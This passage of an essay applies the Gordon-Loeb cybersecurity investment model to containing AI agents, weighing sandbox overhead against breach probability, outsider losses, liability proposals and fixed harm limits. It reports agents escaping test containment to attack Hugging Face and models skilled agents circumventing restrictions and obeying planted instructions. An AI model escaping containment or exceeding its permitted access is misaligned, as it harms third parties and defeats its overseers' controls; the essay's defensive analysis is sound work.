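Attackers also respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards. It finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and that the Gordon-Loeb model generally recommends spending too little. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to clustered attacks, which are closer to what happens when one agent finds a way out and tells the others.

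Willemson sees no reason to assume that the original curves describe any real system, and nobody seems to have measured such a curve for agent sandboxes. Teams therefore have no good basis for setting their budget at 37% of the expected loss, but a team spending well above that has reason to check whether the last control it added was worth the money.

### Measuring the overhead

The break-even test depends on four assumptions: the company can measure the overhead, it can estimate p, it bears the whole loss, and the boundary is equally likely to hold whether or not the agent fails.

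The overhead is the easiest of these to measure, since the team can time its work with and without the boundary, but the margin for error is small. An overhead of 4 per cent is 96 minutes of a 40-hour week. The strong boundary is no longer worthwhile if each engineer loses more than about 134 minutes a week, so underestimating the loss by about 38 minutes would reverse the decision.

That time is harder to price. Salaries are a convenient measure, but a company normally hires engineers because it expects their work to be worth more than they cost. If an hour of their time is worth 1.5 times what they are paid for it, C rises to $750,000 and the boundary costs more than it is expected to save. Work that never happens is even harder to price, because nobody records the experiments an engineer decided not to try.

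A team can also overestimate C by counting work it would have done anyway for good design. If a sandbox saves more time on permission prompts than it takes up, as in the earlier example, C is negative and the team doesn't need to estimate p.

### Estimating a rare probability

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities their model needs. The break-even figure makes the job a little easier, because the team only has to decide whether p is above or below 2.3%, which is roughly one failure in 43 years.

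The team can't tell from its own history whether p is below 2.3%. If p were exactly 2.3%, the team would still have a 79% chance of going ten years without such a failure. To be 95% confident that p was lower, it would need about 127 failure-free years of data, either its own or combined with that of similar teams. A single team's models would change hundreds of times over that period.

A team can also estimate p from smaller pieces, some of which it can test. Suppose one in 10,000 of its 110,000 yearly runs, or 11 runs, encounters a planted instruction, the agent obeys 1% of the time, and a quarter of those runs can reach something that would let the failure spread. The yearly chance is then 11 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about 2.7%.

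Whether the strong boundary is worth its cost depends heavily on how often the agent obeys an attacker. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.1% for single attacks on one of its models. At that rate, p would be about 0.3%, and the boundary would clearly cost more than it saves. At the 5% Anthropic reported for repeated attacks, p would be about 13%, and the boundary would save much more than it costs.

A single best guess is not much use when the range is that wide. The team could start with controls that are worth their overhead even at the low end, such as a read-only account, and postpone those with higher overhead until it has tested its own agent. It should also record its assumptions about attackers, because p depends on the attackers as much as on the model.

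### When skill raises both probabilities

The formula is correct if q is the chance that the boundary fails once the agent has failed. But a team is likely to measure q with ordinary tests and then multiply as if the two failures were independent, which is a mistake if the same ability causes both.

OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were mainly those using extremely high reasoning effort. As agents reasoned for longer, some tried riskier strategies. The runs most likely to misbehave were therefore also the best equipped to escape containment.

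Suppose the 50-engineer team's agent can fail in two ways. It can make an ordinary mistake, which gets past the boundary 5% of the time, or it can make a skilled attempt to get round a restriction, which succeeds 80% of the time. The team then switches to a more capable model, which makes fewer mistakes but more skilled attempts:

| | Ordinary mistakes, per year | Skilled attempts, per year | p | q | Yearly benefit of the boundary |
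|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | 1% | 3% | 30% | $620,000 |
| More capable model | 1% | 2% | 3% | 55% | $398,000 |

The overall chance of failure is the same, so a team that counted only failures would not notice that the boundary no longer pays for itself. If the team had tested the boundary only against ordinary mistakes, it would have estimated q at 5% and the benefit at about $841,000. A more capable model may well raise p too, which would increase both the benefit of any boundary that still works and the loss it fails to prevent.

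Failing the test means that the boundary no longer reduces the expected loss enough to justify its price. The team can improve the boundary, go back to the older model or reduce what the agent can reach, but it shouldn't remove the boundary because the agent has become better at escaping. If a restricted database account cut L from $30 million to $5 million, the expected loss would fall from $900,000 to $150,000 a year, even if the sandbox never contained the agent.

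### Losses a company could not survive

A 3% chance of losing $30 million has the same expected loss as a guaranteed bill for $900,000. A large company that faces many such risks can reasonably treat the two as equal, since its good and bad years average out, but a small company may not survive its first bad year.

Gordon and Loeb said that their model was not meant for catastrophic losses, and they assumed that losses stay below some very large amount. They also noted that the more a company dislikes risk, the more it should spend on security.

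One way to allow for this is to weight losses by how much they would harm the company. If the company is worth $40 million and regards every halving of its value as equally bad, a common way to model caution, it would pay up to about $1.6 million a year to remove a 3% chance of losing $30 million. By the same calculation, even the weak boundary in the first table would be worth its $550,000 cost.

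That adjustment helps only with losses the company would bear. A company worth $40 million can't lose more than $40 million. If its agent causes $300 million of damage, other people bear at least $260 million of it, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part.

### Losses that fall on other people

Hugging Face's systems were attacked, although the company had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test environments. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on boundaries that mainly protect others.

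Suppose a spreading failure at the 50-engineer team's company would also cost outsiders $20 million, while a contained failure would cost them nothing. The weak boundary is then worth $354,000 a year to the company and $240,000 to outsiders. The $594,000 total exceeds the $550,000 overhead, so the boundary is worth having, but the company would lose $196,000 a year by paying for it. Paying would make financial sense for the company only if it expected to cover at least 82% of outsiders' losses.

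Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended their model to include harm to others. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the best amount to spend for society exceeds the best amount for the company by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. In this example, that is at most $221,000, which raises the ceiling from about $331,000 to about $552,000. The package that looked too expensive for the company alone is just under the new ceiling.

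Liability law is the obvious way to make companies count these losses, but it is unclear how far it currently reaches. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, although experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays. In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate there that includes the question of who should be responsible for harm caused during testing.

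Members of the US Congress have proposed several remedies, none of which is law:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that there would be civil penalties for violations and that states could set stricter rules.
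- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, under criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

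The 50-engineer team runs an agent on another company's model, so its incentives depend heavily on who is liable. If only the model's developer is liable, it has a reason to train the model better and ship safer defaults, but the team has no new reason to restrict its database account. Making operators liable would give the team a reason to do so.

Liability also has limits that better drafting can't remove. A victim has to find out what happened and trace it to a company, and that company has to be able to pay for the harm. If the team expects outsiders to recover half of what they lose, it will count only $10 million of the $20 million, and the weak boundary will still look like a bad purchase.

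### The cost of not using the agent

Besides running an agent with or without a boundary, a company can decide not to use it. Anthropic argues that companies give up more by making this choice as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team. It says the calculation therefore "tips heavily toward adoption", provided that companies can make the products safe. Anthropic sells such agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound up to a point, because a company that counts only the harm an agent might do, and not the work it would do, will be too cautious.

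The table shows what this does to the 50-engineer team's decision with the strong boundary. Each figure is the value of the agent's work, minus the overhead and the expected loss:

| | Work worth $0.5 million a year | Work worth $1 million | Work worth $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent without the boundary | −$400,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Agent with the boundary | −$242,000 | $258,000 | $1,258,000 |

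As the work becomes more valuable, using the agent becomes the better choice, but the boundary adds $158,000 in every column. The value of the work therefore has no bearing, by itself, on whether to contain the agent.

An agent often becomes more useful because someone has given it more access, which also strengthens the case for the boundary. Suppose connecting the agent to more systems doubles the value of its work to $2 million and also doubles L to $60 million. The boundary's yearly benefit rises to about $1.4 million, and the break-even probability falls from 2.3% to about 1.2%.

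The argument is most persuasive when applied to delay. If the agent's work is worth $1 million a year, waiting a month for the boundary costs about $83,000. Running without the boundary for that month adds an expected loss of $75,000, so on these figures the two choices cost almost the same. A team could start the agent in a disposable sandbox with no real credentials, then connect the database once the boundary is ready.

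### Fixed limits on harm

A fixed limit rules out certain harms, or certain levels of risk, regardless of the benefits. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview worked much like a fixed limit, because the possible damage ruled out a release no matter how useful the model would have been.

The case for limits is strongest for rare, severe harms to other people, where the break-even test is least reliable. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a boundary that costs $550,000 a year fails the test even if it contains the agent perfectly. Yet the people at risk have not agreed to the risk and may get nothing from the agent, and an estimate of one in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The company making the estimate also profits from a low one. And if the value of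 agents keeps growing, companies that use a purely economic test will all accept a little more risk every year.

The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit, because a high threshold can in effect permit everything below it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

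Limits also depend on estimates of probability. Almost any capable model could take part in a billion-dollar disaster, so "threatens" has to mean something like "is likely enough to cause", and someone has to say how likely. Regulators can partly avoid this by limiting things that are easier to observe. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would let a federal AI standards body limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. An inspector can check whether a company kept to such a limit without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, although a badly chosen limit could stop useful work and prevent little harm.

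For most of the decisions an architect makes, the break-even test is the better guide, because the losses are modest, the company bears them and it can correct a mistake next quarter. Fixed limits suit harm that falls on outsiders, that nobody can undo or that the company could never pay for:

| Decision | Better guide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a prototype with made-up data needs a virtual machine | Break-even test | The company can lose very little |
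| How many package updates to review | Break-even test, one step at a time | The team can count the delays and adjust |
| Whether an agent that reads customer records may also send data to outside sites | Fixed limit | Customers bear the loss, and nobody can take back a leak |
| Whether to test a model's hacking skills, safeguards off, on a network with a route to the internet | Fixed limit | Outsiders bear the loss, and the model's skill raises both p and q |

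Once a company has set a limit, overhead matters again, because there is usually more than one way to meet the limit. The 50-engineer team might decide that no session may have both customer records and an open route to the internet. It could meet that rule by closing the route, removing the records, or splitting the work between two agents with a reviewed handover. It no longer needs to estimate p to choose between them. If all three meet the rule equally well, it can choose the one that slows its engineers least.
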